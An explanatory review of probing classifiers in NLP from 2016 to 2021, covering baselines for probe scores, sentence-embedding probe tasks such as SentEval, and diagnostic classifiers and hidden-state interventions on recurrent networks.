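# Probing Language Models, 2016 to 2021: From Diagnostic Classifiers to BERTology

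## Background: reading information out of a network's internal vectors

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds in the vectors it computes between its input and its output. A researcher runs a set of sentences through a trained network without changing its weights, records the vectors it produces, and trains a small classifier to predict something about the sentences from those vectors alone, such as which words are verbs. If the classifier does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain that information in a form the classifier could use. The method became standard in natural language processing between about 2016 and 2021. The networks of those years worked well, but nobody could tell what they had learned by looking at their internal numbers. Belinkov (2021), in the short critical review *Probing Classifiers*, names this opacity as a main motivation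 for probing.

### From word vectors to BERT

A neural network computes with numbers, so it must first represent each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector. The program word2vec learns these vectors from raw text. Its skip-gram variant adjusts each word's vector to better predict nearby words, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vectors are static, so "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or a loan.

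Recurrent networks take a word's context into account. They process a sentence one word at a time, updating a vector, the hidden state, from its previous value and the new word's vector. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a memory cell and a set of learned gates, numbers between zero and one that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new input to add and how much to pass on. The gates help the network retain information across many words, which plain recurrent networks tend to lose. A second LSTM can take the hidden states of the first as its input. Each LSTM in such a stack is a layer, and it computes a new vector for every word. A representation is the vector that a network computes for a word, a span or a sentence at a given layer, and the encoder is the network under study.

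ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) made vectors of this kind popular. Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, built it from a two-layer LSTM that runs left to right and another that runs right to left. Both are language models, networks trained to predict words from other words. Training maximizes log p(word | earlier words) + log p(word | later words), summed over all positions in the text. The training text had 30 million sentences, or roughly a billion words, according to *Generalized Optimal Linear Orders* (2021), a thesis that uses the trained encoder. Peters and colleagues recommended passing a mixture of all ELMo's layers to other systems. In the notation of *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing* (2019), a word's vector is γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂), where h₀ is a context-free vector computed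 from the word's letters, h₁ and h₂ come from the two LSTM layers, the weights s add up to one, and γ sets the overall scale. The receiving system learns γ and the weights for its own task. This is called scalar mixing, and several probing designs adopted it.

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, processes all the words of a sentence at once. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies, describes how each layer works. A layer contains several attention heads. For every token (a word or a piece of a word), a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The head compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens in the input, turns the matches into weights, and uses them to average the values. The new vector for "bank" may therefore come largely from the value of "river". The layer then combines the outputs of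 its heads and runs them through a fully connected layer. Skip connections add each stage's input back to its output, and a normalization step keeps the numbers in range.

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a stack of such layers, trained at Google on raw text with two tasks. In masked language modeling, randomly chosen tokens are hidden and the network predicts them from the words on both sides; in next-sentence prediction, it predicts whether two sentences were adjacent in the original text. The tokens must be hidden because a network that uses both sides would otherwise have the answer in its input. ELMo processes the two directions separately and combines only their outputs, whereas every layer of BERT uses left and right context together. With one added output layer and further training of all the weights, known as fine-tuning, BERT set new records on eleven language tasks.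 Much larger models have since far surpassed those records, but for about three years BERT was the network researchers most wanted to examine.

### The probing framework

Belinkov's notation distinguishes the parts of this design. The original model f, trained on a dataset D_O, maps an input x to an output y, and its representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g is trained on a separate labeled dataset, D_P, to map f_l(x) to a property z. In Belinkov's example, f labels texts by sentiment while g predicts parts of speech from the vectors inside f. The result is a performance score, PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), which depends on all four arguments and so does not measure the original model alone. A more powerful probe, more probing data, or different training text for the original model can each change the score.

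For example, the encoder might be BERT and the property part of speech. The probing dataset is then a treebank, a collection of sentences with a grammatical label on every word. It might contain "She will book a flight", with "book" as a verb, and "She lent me the book", with "book" as a noun. The researcher sets some sentences aside for testing and runs all the sentences through BERT with its weights frozen, so the experiment doesn't change them. At one layer, say the sixth, the researcher stores each word's vector with its label. BERT splits some words into pieces, so the researcher also needs a rule for choosing one vector for the whole word. Common choices are the first piece's vector and the average over the pieces. The rest of the experiment uses only the resulting table of vectors and labels.

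The probe is often a logistic regression. It multiplies a vector h by a matrix of weights W and adds an offset b, which yields one score for each part of speech. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, giving softmax(Wh + b). Training adjusts only W and b to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy, the share of words in held-out sentences that it labels correctly. To test another layer, the researcher trains a new probe on that layer's vectors.

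A good score shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the representation better than some stated baseline can. A property counts as used if removing or altering it inside the network changes the network's output. A good score doesn't show this, because the procedure above doesn't include BERT's own predictions in the score. A bad score is harder to interpret. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, assumed that a property no classifier can learn to predict is not encoded, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". The qualification is needed because a logistic regression will miss any property that takes a more complicated function to extract.

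### Forerunners and names

The design is older than BERT and ELMo. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained linear classifiers on the static vectors of single words in seven languages. The classifiers predicted the word's part of speech, the part of speech of the word it depends on, the grammatical relation between the two, and gender, case, number and tense where the language and the data had them. Classifiers trained on skip-gram vectors predicted part of speech with 94.4 percent accuracy. Köhn also proved that such a classifier divides the vector space into convex regions, one for each class. High accuracy therefore means that the nouns, for instance, lie together in one region, with no other class in between.

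Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tested whether word2vec vectors contain facts about the world. They trained a logistic regression to predict a country's entries in FreeBase, a public database, and tested it on countries held out of training. For latitude and longitude, a country's predicted rank was typically off by 7 percent of the length of the list, compared with 30 percent for guessing the mean. The probe also predicted international dialing codes well, because the codes follow geography, with those that begin with 2 lying in Africa. It did worse than guessing the mean on numeric ISO country codes, which run roughly in alphabetical order. The dialing codes are an early warning that a probe can succeed at predicting one property by relying on another that is correlated with it.

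Alain and Bengio studied image networks by fitting a linear classifier, or probe, to the output of successive layers. They compared these probes to thermometers, which measure temperature in many places without changing it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into classes, the probes' error in predicting the class fell almost steadily from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last layer they list. A linear probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract a property, and deeper layers can make this easier while losing information overall. The falling error is therefore consistent with the data processing inequality, a theorem that rules out a later layer holding more information about the label than an earlier one. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the image. The dump holds more information, but a person could recognize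 the lion in time to escape only from the picture.

Most of the names for this method date from the second half of 2016. On 12 August, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik presented *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (2016) at a workshop in Berlin. They cited as precedents the work of Gupta and colleagues and neuroscience studies that decode patterns of human brain activity. Adi and colleagues released their "auxiliary prediction tasks" the same month, and Alain and Bengio released their "linear classifier probes" in October. Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema followed with *Diagnostic Classifiers* (2016) at a workshop in Barcelona on 9 December. By then, Shi, Padhi and Knight had applied the same idea to a translation network. "Probe" became the usual name, and it has stayed in use longer than the networks it was first applied to. *LPASS* (2025) describes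 placing a linear probe after each layer as typical for large language models. The name "BERTology" came later, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar attribute it in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) to the large number of papers that BERT's popularity produced.

### What a score of 87.8 percent means

Suppose the part-of-speech probe gets 87.8 percent of the held-out words right. Belinkov uses this same number to ask whether such a result is high or low. We can't tell from the number alone, but we can by making four comparisons.

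The simplest baseline is the majority class, the score of a rule that ignores the vector and always gives the most frequent label. Gupta and colleagues tested a probe on yes-or-no facts about cities. Most of these facts are false of most cities (a city lies in only one county, for example), so a rule that always answered "no" got 97 percent right, while the probe got 99 percent. For countries, the rule got 86 percent and the probe got 90.

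For words in context, the lexical baseline is stricter. The researcher trains the same probe on context-free word vectors. "Book" then has the same vector in both of the sentences above, so the probe must give it the same label twice and be wrong once. The probe can still score well, because most words have one dominant part of speech. Köhn's classifiers reached 94.4 percent without any context. Scores from different datasets are not exactly comparable, but 87.8 percent from BERT would be disappointing next to that figure. Only the margin over the lexical baseline is evidence that the encoder has added context to its vectors.

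Part of that margin may not come from training. A random encoder has the same architecture as the real one but untrained weights. It still passes on the identity of each word, mixed with some information about the neighboring words, and a probe with enough labeled examples can exploit this mixture. Alain and Bengio observed the effect in a small network for handwritten digits. Before any training, the test error of their probes fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across the network's random layers. Only the trained encoder's improvement over the random one can be attributed to training.

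The skyline is the best achievable score on the same task. Researchers have taken it from human performance, from the best published system, or from a network trained directly for the property, without a frozen encoder. Gupta and colleagues gave their probe the database entries, which it only had to copy, and it scored 96 percent for countries. The 90 percent from word vectors is therefore four points above the baseline and six below the skyline. Köhn estimated a skyline by giving each word its most frequent class. A classifier without context can do no better, because it must give a form like "put" the same label whether it is present or past. A contextual encoder can use the surrounding words to tell the two apart, so for it the same figure serves as a baseline.

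If the lexical baseline were 87 and the skyline 97, a score of 87.8 would mean that context added almost nothing. If the baseline were 70 and the skyline 89, the same score would be close to the best possible.

No baseline can show that a network uses the information a probe finds, so researchers combined several kinds of evidence. Classifiers trained on the vectors of sentences, words and spans show which properties can be decoded at all. Controlled comparisons keep the probe fixed and change the encoder's training task or architecture to find what causes a difference in score. Layer-by-layer measurements show at which depth a property is easiest to extract. Geometric studies measure distances and angles between vectors directly, without a probe. Behavioral tests check the network's predictions instead of its vectors, for example whether it scores the grammatical sentence higher in a minimal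 pair (two sentences that differ in a single feature). Interventions alter a representation while the network runs and record whether the output changes, which is the most direct test of whether the network uses the information. Surveys compare findings across many studies, and the one by Rogers and colleagues found that different probing methods can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same network.

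## Classifiers on whole-sentence vectors

Many language systems built before BERT compressed a whole sentence into one vector and passed it to another program, which might classify the sentence's sentiment or compare it with a second sentence. Much of the early probing work tested how much information about the sentence this vector keeps. The simplest way to build one is to average the vectors of the words, but this ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. An LSTM auto-encoder has an encoder that reads the words in order and outputs a vector, and a decoder that is trained to reproduce the sentence from that vector. After training, researchers discard the decoder and use the encoder to produce sentence vectors.

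### Length, word content and word order

Adi and colleagues compared averaged skip-gram vectors with LSTM auto-encoders. They trained both on a million Wikipedia sentences, in five sizes from 100 to 1,000 dimensions. They then trained the probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, on 150,000 of the same sentences, tuned it on another 25,000 and tested it on a further 25,000. They reused the encoders' training text to test the vectors at their best.

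In the length task, the probe sorted sentences into eight bins, from 5–8 words up to 34–70 words. Always choosing the most common bin gives 20 percent accuracy. In the word-content task, the probe received a sentence vector and a word vector and decided whether the word occurred in the sentence. Each positive example used a random word from the sentence. Adi and colleagues drew the negatives from words that served as positives for other sentences, because they found that when negatives came from the whole corpus, classifiers memorized which words tended to be positive and ignored the sentence. In the word-order task, the probe received the sentence vector and the vectors of two of its words, and decided which word came first. Every pair appeared once in each order. Chance accuracy is 50 percent for both content and order.

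With enough dimensions, the LSTM vectors scored between 82 and 87 percent on length, and the 1,000-dimensional version reached 91 percent on order. The averages scored 45 to 65 percent on length and 70 percent on order, well above the baselines even though averaging ignores word order. On word content, averages with 100 or 300 dimensions beat the LSTM by a wide margin. The LSTM's content score peaked at 750 dimensions and then dropped, even as the auto-encoder kept getting better at reproducing sentences. Adi and colleagues suspect that the largest decoder could predict likely words well enough to rely less on the encoder. If so, an auto-encoder's success at reproducing sentences is a poor measure of what its vectors contain.

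### How an average reveals length and order

Adi and colleagues tested whether the probe was recognizing words characteristic of long sentences by replacing every word with a random one from the dictionary, keeping each sentence's length. Accuracy fell only slightly, so word identity explains little of the result. They then found that the norm of the averaged vectors (their distance from the origin) shrinks as sentences get longer.

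Averaging more word vectors tends to produce a sentence vector with a smaller norm. Suppose the n word vectors of a sentence are independent random vectors with mean zero and average squared norm σ², and let s = (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n be their average. When ‖s‖² is expanded, the products of different words average out to zero, leaving n squared norms divided by n². The expected value of ‖s‖² is therefore σ²/n, and the norm is roughly σ/√n. The norm is about σ/2 for a four-word sentence and σ/4 for a sixteen-word sentence, but it falls only from 0.167σ to 0.158σ between 36 and 40 words, so it separates short sentences much better than long ones. Adi and colleagues observed this flattening in their data. The exact rate is an idealization, since the words of a real sentence are not independent and their vectors don't center exactly on zero.

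Averaged word vectors scored 70 percent on the order task mostly because English words have typical positions. For example, "she" usually comes before the verb. When Adi and colleagues gave the probe only the two word vectors, without the sentence vector, the score for averages dropped by about three points, while the LSTM's dropped much further. When they shuffled the words of every sentence, the averages fell to chance on order, but the LSTM did almost as well as before on all three tasks. A fair baseline for the order task is therefore closer to 67 percent than to 50.

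Skip-thought vectors, whose encoder learns by predicting the sentences before and after the current one, showed a different pattern. Shuffling the words lowered their accuracy on length from 82.1 to 68.2 percent and on order from 81.1 to 76.5 percent, which suggests that this encoder relies on normal English word order.

### Semantic roles and negation

A vector could preserve length and order without preserving who did what to whom. Ettinger and colleagues designed tests for this in their 2016 paper. In one dataset, every sentence contained the word "school", either as the agent, which performs the action, or as the patient, which undergoes it. They mixed active and passive sentences, so the first noun was not always the agent. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 sentences got 48.0 and 48.6 percent right, about chance, with two kinds of averaged word vectors, and 91.2 percent with skip-thought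 vectors. With all three kinds of vector, classifiers could detect perfectly whether a sentence contained "school". Ettinger and colleagues cautioned that fairly simple rules about word order could be enough to classify sentences this simple by role.

They also proposed, but didn't run, a test of negation scope, the part of a sentence that a "not" applies to. It would compare "the professor that did not like the school recommended the researcher" with "the professor that liked the school did not recommend the researcher". The two sentences contain nearly the same words, but the professor recommends the researcher only in the first.

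In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) tested both properties again with stricter controls. They wrote a program that generates sentences with varied structures, including relative clauses, and tested the role probe only on noun–verb pairs absent from its training data. They also probed averaged vectors, which hold no information about the word order of their own sentence, so a score above chance would reveal a shortcut in the data. The averages scored 51.3 percent on roles, 50.9 on negation and 55.0 on word order, so the new sentences had removed most of the regularities behind the earlier 70 percent.

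On these sentences, skip-thought vectors scored only 62 to 63 percent on roles. InferSent, a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 50.1. Negation looked much easier, and three of the four order-sensitive encoders scored between 96 and 99 percent. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these encoders link a negation to the next verb, even across intervening adverbs. The fourth encoder, which scored 74.7, also read each sentence backward, so that the verb came before the "not". If the suspicion is right, the high scores reflect a rule of thumb rather than a full representation of negation.

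### Ten tasks for comparing encoders

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built a standard set of tasks that later researchers could reuse. They drew sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books. Each task had 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers from every class. The probe received only the sentence vector. Conneau and colleagues released the data as part of SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence vectors.

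Two tasks concern the surface of the sentence. The classifier predicts which of six length bins the sentence falls into, and which of 1,000 medium-frequency words it contains. Every sentence in the word task contains exactly one of those words.

Three tasks concern syntax. In bigram shift, the probe detects whether two neighboring words are swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?" In tree depth, it predicts the number of levels of nested phrases in the sentence. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so Conneau and colleagues sampled the data to remove this correlation. In top constituents, the probe predicts the sequence of the sentence's main parts, such as an adverb phrase followed by a noun phrase and a verb phrase.

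The remaining five tasks are semantic. In three of them, the probe predicts the tense of the main verb, the number (singular or plural) of its subject and the number of its object, respectively. No target word appears in both training and test data, which prevents the probe from memorizing that "lied" is past tense. In semantic odd man out, the probe detects whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original, as in "real or a spoonful" for "real or a ploy". The replacement forms word pairs with its neighbors that are about as frequent as the original pairs, so the probe can't detect it just by spotting a rare pair. In coordination inversion, the probe detects whether two joined clauses have been swapped, as in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories". Clause lengths are balanced across original and inverted sentences.

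Conneau and colleagues compared three architectures. Two used a pair of LSTMs reading the sentence in opposite directions. One of these took the last hidden state as the sentence vector, and the other, BiLSTM-max, took the largest value in each dimension across all words. The third was a convolutional network, which combines neighboring words through small sliding windows. They trained each on seven tasks: translating English into French, into German, and into Finnish, reproducing the sentence, writing out its parse tree, predicting the next sentence, and judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. They also tested each with random weights. The table gives percent accuracies for averaged word vectors, untrained BiLSTM-max, and BiLSTM-max trained on French translation.

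| Task | Classes | Averaged vectors | Untrained BiLSTM-max | Translation BiLSTM-max | Human bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 6 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Word content | 1,000 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Bigram shift | 2 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tree depth | 8 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | 20 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Tense | 2 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
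| Subject number | 2 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Object number | 2 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Semantic odd man out | 2 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Coordination inversion | 2 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

Some encoders exceed the human bound because it doesn't always measure human performance. For bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion, crowd workers judged 1,000 sentences per task. For tree depth, top constituents, tense and number, an automatic parser produced the labels, and the bound is the share that one of the researchers found correct in a sample of 200. An encoder that shares the parser's errors can score above the bound. The BiLSTM-max trained to write out parse trees reached 95.1 percent on subject number, which Conneau and colleagues attribute to its learning the same parser's mistakes.

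The averages do well on tense because a probe can succeed without finding the main verb. In 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. The untrained encoder's score of 73.3 percent on odd man out, which training on translation didn't improve, is harder to explain. Conneau and colleagues couldn't identify what the probe relied on. The probe labeled 83 percent of a sample of sentences as altered, whereas people judged 62 percent to be intact. Without the untrained baseline, the gap between 54.2 percent for the averages and 73.2 percent for the translation encoder would have looked like evidence that translation teaches a network which words make sense together.

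Conneau and colleagues also compared probe scores with results on downstream tasks, which are practical uses of sentence vectors such as classifying sentiment or measuring the similarity of two sentences. Across more than 40 sets of vectors, word content correlated positively with every downstream task, while length correlated negatively with most of them. Odd man out and coordination inversion had the most positive correlations after word content. However, the vectors that captured the most grammar were not the most useful. The parse-tree encoder led on tree depth but scored 36.1 on one similarity benchmark, compared with 76.6 for the encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These correlations compare whole encoders, so they can't show which property a downstream classifier relies on.

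### What a low score means

The auto-encoder tested by Conneau and colleagues is a problem for Adi and colleagues' premise that a vector does not usefully encode information that no classifier can predict from it. The BiLSTM-max version scored 17.5 percent on word content, compared with 88.8 percent for the same network untrained. Yet it was trained to reproduce the words of its input sentence from the vector alone. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the vector stores the words in a complicated form that their probe could not easily read. Whether an encoding is useful therefore depends on what is used to read it, since a decoder may be able to extract information that a small classifier misses.

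A more flexible probe can recover some of the information that a simple one misses. For the French-translation encoder, replacing logistic regression with a network with a hidden layer raised accuracy on tree depth from 45.7 to 51.7 percent, but on tense only from 87.8 to 89.5 percent. However, a more flexible probe may also memorize its training data.

The amount of training data can also change which encoder appears to be better. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) trained four kinds of probe on between 2,000 and 100,000 sentences and compared how seven encoders scored at each size. For three kinds of probe, the scores at different sizes had an average correlation above 0.8. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats its inputs as independent, the average was about 0.6 and the lowest correlation was 0.2. The English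 results also did not carry over to Turkish, Russian and Georgian.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a way to choose the size of the training set in advance. The researcher runs a small pilot study with two encoders or two probes and notes the difference in accuracy. A formula from learning theory then gives the number of training sentences needed to bring each probe within half that difference of its best possible accuracy. For 4,096-dimensional vectors and a margin of five points, they calculate about 40,000 sentences. But they miscounted the possible probes, multiplying the number of weights by the 2³² values each can take instead of raising 2³² to the number of weights. With the correct count, the formula gives over 70 million sentences. Their experiments are better evidence for the method, because in their case studies the recommended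 sizes always gave more than an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between the two probes.

### Information in the norm

In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) used the ten datasets to separate the information in a vector's norm from the information in its direction. They isolated the norm by replacing each vector with a random one of the same norm, and the direction by randomizing only the norm. They trained every probe 50 times and scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

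For sentence length, averaged GloVe vectors (another kind of static word vector) scored 0.948 when intact, 0.938 without the norm and 0.548 with only the norm. The norm does encode length, as the calculation above predicts, but the probe scored almost as well without it, possibly because the word vectors have a nonzero mean. Averages of many words would then lie close to that mean, while averages of few words would scatter more widely around it, so direction would also change with length. The score with only the norm may be low partly because the probe failed to recover the norm from 300 otherwise random numbers.

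BERT's norms carry different information. Klubička and Kelleher averaged its last-layer vectors for each sentence and found almost no length information in the norm, with a probe score of 0.505. They note that the explanation Adi and colleagues gave does not apply because BERT's values are not centered on zero. A probe given only the norm scored 0.556 on bigram shift and 0.527 on odd man out, which are small but statistically reliable effects. Sentences with swapped or out-of-place words tended to have smaller norms. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare sentence vectors, discards this information because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

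### Later use of the ten tasks

The tasks stayed in use longer than the encoders they were made for. In 2019, Jawahar and colleagues ran them on every layer of BERT. *A State-Vector Framework for Dataset Effects* (2023) used eight of them, cut to a tenth of their original size, to describe the state of fine-tuned encoders as a list of probe scores. In 2025, typical linear probes for large language models still combine a frozen network with a small classifier.

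## Diagnostic classifiers as tests of how a recurrent network computes

A recurrent network computes a hidden state after every word, so a researcher can probe it partway through a sentence as well as at the end. In 2016, Veldhoen and colleagues used these intermediate states to test how a network arrives at its answer. They proposed an algorithm the network might be following, worked out which values the algorithm would have to store after each word, and trained a probe, which they called a diagnostic classifier, to predict those values from the hidden states. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) give a fuller account in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*.

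### A language of nested arithmetic

The method needs sentences whose meaning can be computed exactly at every point. Hupkes and colleagues therefore used an artificial language with words for the integers from −10 to 10, plus, minus, and the two brackets. The meaning of an expression is its value. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, as in (5 − (2 + 3)). L4 is the set of expressions with four numerals. Because brackets count as words, an L9 expression is 33 words long.

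Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks, which have no gates, and 20 gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks on 3,000 expressions from each of L1, L2, L4, L5 and L7. A GRU resembles an LSTM but has no separate memory cell. Its new hidden state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate computed from the new word, and a gate sets the weights. Each network had only 15 hidden units, and a linear output layer predicted the expression's value from the last hidden state.

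The test expressions had one to nine numerals. Expressions with three, six, eight or nine numerals (L3, L6, L8 and L9) were absent from training, and L8 and L9 were longer than anything the networks had processed before. Most GRUs handled these lengths well, and their squared error rose slowly as expressions got longer. Three of the simple recurrent networks failed even on L3. Hupkes and colleagues left open whether the other 17 had learned anything about brackets. Hupkes and Zuidema (2018) concluded in a short version of the paper, published under the same title, that simple recurrent networks cannot find a general solution.

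Before training any probes, Hupkes and colleagues plotted the activations of the 15 units in the best GRU while it processed a few expressions. Two units changed sharply whenever the network should have switched between adding and subtracting, but one of them had almost no weight in the output layer. Plots like this also miss information that is spread over several units. A probe takes all the units as input, and researchers can compare accuracies measured over thousands of expressions.

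### The cumulative and the recursive strategy

In the expression (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)), which equals 12, the recursive strategy evaluates each bracket separately. When a bracket opens, the strategy puts the result so far and the operator in front of the bracket on a stack, then starts again from zero. When the bracket closes, it takes both off the stack and uses the operator to combine the saved result with the new one.

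The cumulative strategy keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it appears. It needs no stack of results, but it must track whether to add or subtract the next number, a variable that Hupkes and colleagues call the mode. The mode flips at every minus sign and, when a bracket closes, returns to its value from before the bracket opened. In the example, 7 follows a minus sign but is inside a bracket that is itself subtracted, so the strategy adds it.

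| Numeral just read | Cumulative: operation | Cumulative: running total | Recursive: result in current bracket | Recursive: result on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | add | 8 | 8 | none |
| 5 | subtract | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | add | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| 2 | add | 12 | −4 | 8 |

Both strategies end at 12, the recursive one by computing 8 − (−4) as its last step, so the network's answers don't show which one it uses. The last hidden state doesn't show this either, because the output layer reads the answer from it in both cases. The strategies differ in their intermediate values. If the hidden state held only the running total, a linear probe could recover 3, 10 and 12 but not 5, −2 and −4, since the same total can occur with many different bracket results. Hupkes and colleagues used a linear probe so that it would read a value from the hidden state without doing the arithmetic itself.

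### How well each strategy fitted

For the best GRU, the predictions of the probe for the cumulative strategy had a correlation of 0.95 with the running totals over 5,000 L9 expressions, compared with 0.52 for the recursive strategy. A second probe predicted the mode with an accuracy of 0.98 to 1.0 on expressions of up to five numerals and 0.93 on L9. Because the mode often differs from the latest operator, the network has to combine the operators with the brackets around them to get it right. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative strategy and is unlikely to keep a full stack of results.

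The fit was only approximate. The running total should stay constant while the network reads brackets and operators, but the probe's predictions changed with every word, which suggests that the GRU integrates each number gradually.

The cumulative hypothesis fit even less well on right-branching expressions such as (8 − (5 − (7 − 2))), where every new bracket opens inside the last one. The cumulative probe was inaccurate on these, and the GRU's answers were much worse than on left-branching expressions such as (((8 − 5) − 7) − 2). Veldhoen and colleagues at first called this consistent with the hypothesis, since large stacks should be hard to maintain. The later paper calls it inconsistent, and the algorithm supports that reading, because all the brackets in a right-branching expression close at the end and the cumulative strategy never has to restore an earlier mode before another number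 arrives.

The good fit on left-branching expressions is also weaker evidence than it looks. In (((8 − 5) − 7) − 2), both strategies give 8, 3, −4 and −6 after the four numerals, as does a rule that ignores the brackets and applies the latest operator. The case for the cumulative strategy therefore depends on expressions that mix the two kinds of branching, and Hupkes and colleagues left open how the GRU handles purely right-branching ones. Hupkes's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (2020), later refined the cumulative hypothesis.

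### What a good fit leaves open

Diagnostic classifiers work best for ruling out a strategy. If a probe can't recover the values that an algorithm needs, the network probably isn't running that algorithm. This still assumes that the network would store the values in a form the probe can decode. That assumption is reasonable for a running total, which the linear output layer must eventually use, but less so for the result of an inner bracket, which the network would use only in later, nonlinear steps.

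Accepting a strategy is harder, because different algorithms can produce the same intermediate values. One network might store the mode for every open bracket. Another might store the plain operators in front of those brackets and multiply their signs when it reads a number. Both would have the same running total and the same mode after every word, so the two probes would fit them equally well. A researcher would need to probe the contents of the stack to tell the networks apart.

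A probe can accurately predict a quantity from a network's hidden states even if the network doesn't use that quantity. Hupkes and colleagues treated high accuracy as a sign that the network computes the quantity, but they did not alter the hidden states to check whether the network uses it.

### Subject number in a language model

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, made such a change in a language model trained on ordinary text. An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, as in "the label on the bottles is torn". A noun between the two with the opposite number, like "bottles", is called an attractor. The model passes on a sentence if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. The test set, by Gulordava and colleagues, has 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense variants with the same grammar. The model,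 a two-layer LSTM with 650 units, passed on 78.1 percent of the ordinary sentences and 70.7 percent of the nonsense ones.

Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the main verb is singular or plural. They trained one probe for each of ten components: the hidden state, the memory cell and the three gates in each of two layers. They tested the probes separately on sentences where the model chose the correct verb and sentences where it didn't. The table gives percent accuracies averaged over all words, with chance at 50.

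| Component | Layer 1, correct verb | Layer 1, wrong verb | Layer 2, correct verb | Layer 2, wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 74 | 57 | 90 | 62 |
| Memory cell | 76 | 58 | 91 | 65 |
| Forget gate | 69 | 55 | 86 | 61 |
| Input gate | 68 | 56 | 86 | 60 |
| Output gate | 69 | 56 | 87 | 60 |

Probe accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and the verb, and lower in between. Yet the model usually chose the correct verb, so it must have kept the information throughout. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that the information had changed form. They trained a separate probe at each position from the subject to the verb and tested it at all the others, a technique from neuroscience. In sentences the model handled correctly, the probes from the five positions between subject and verb worked well at one another's positions, but those trained at the subject or the verb transferred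 poorly. The LSTM apparently represents number in one way around the subject and in another, more stable way while it processes the following words. A probe trained at a single position can therefore miss information that is still there.

The same experiment showed where the errors began. In sentences where the model went on to choose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the next word, before any attractor had appeared. At the two positions after the attractor, accuracy fell below chance. Because the probes had only two options, this suggests that the hidden state now encoded the attractor's number instead of the subject's, although Giulianelli and colleagues took it to mean that the number information was gone.

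### Changing the hidden state

Giulianelli and colleagues paused the LSTM after it had read the subject, because the problem began there. They applied the probes to the hidden state and memory cell of both layers and compared each prediction with the correct number. They then moved each vector a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error, and let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence as usual.

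For a logistic probe trained with cross-entropy, the gradient of the error with respect to the vector h is (p − y)w, where w is the probe's weights, p is its predicted probability of "plural", and y is the correct answer, 1 for plural and 0 for singular. Giulianelli and colleagues chose a step size of 0.5, so this step changes h to h + 0.5(y − p)w. The vector moves along the direction of w, and it moves further when the probe's prediction was more wrong.

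The intervention raised accuracy on the agreement test from 78.1 to 85.4 percent for ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent for nonsense ones. The effect lasted, as probes at later words also became more accurate, including those on the gates, which the intervention had not changed directly. The intervention had little effect on the model's other predictions. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model originally scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". After the intervention, the score of "suggest" fell from −5.70 to −6.44, while that of "suggests" barely moved, from −5.75 to −5.69.

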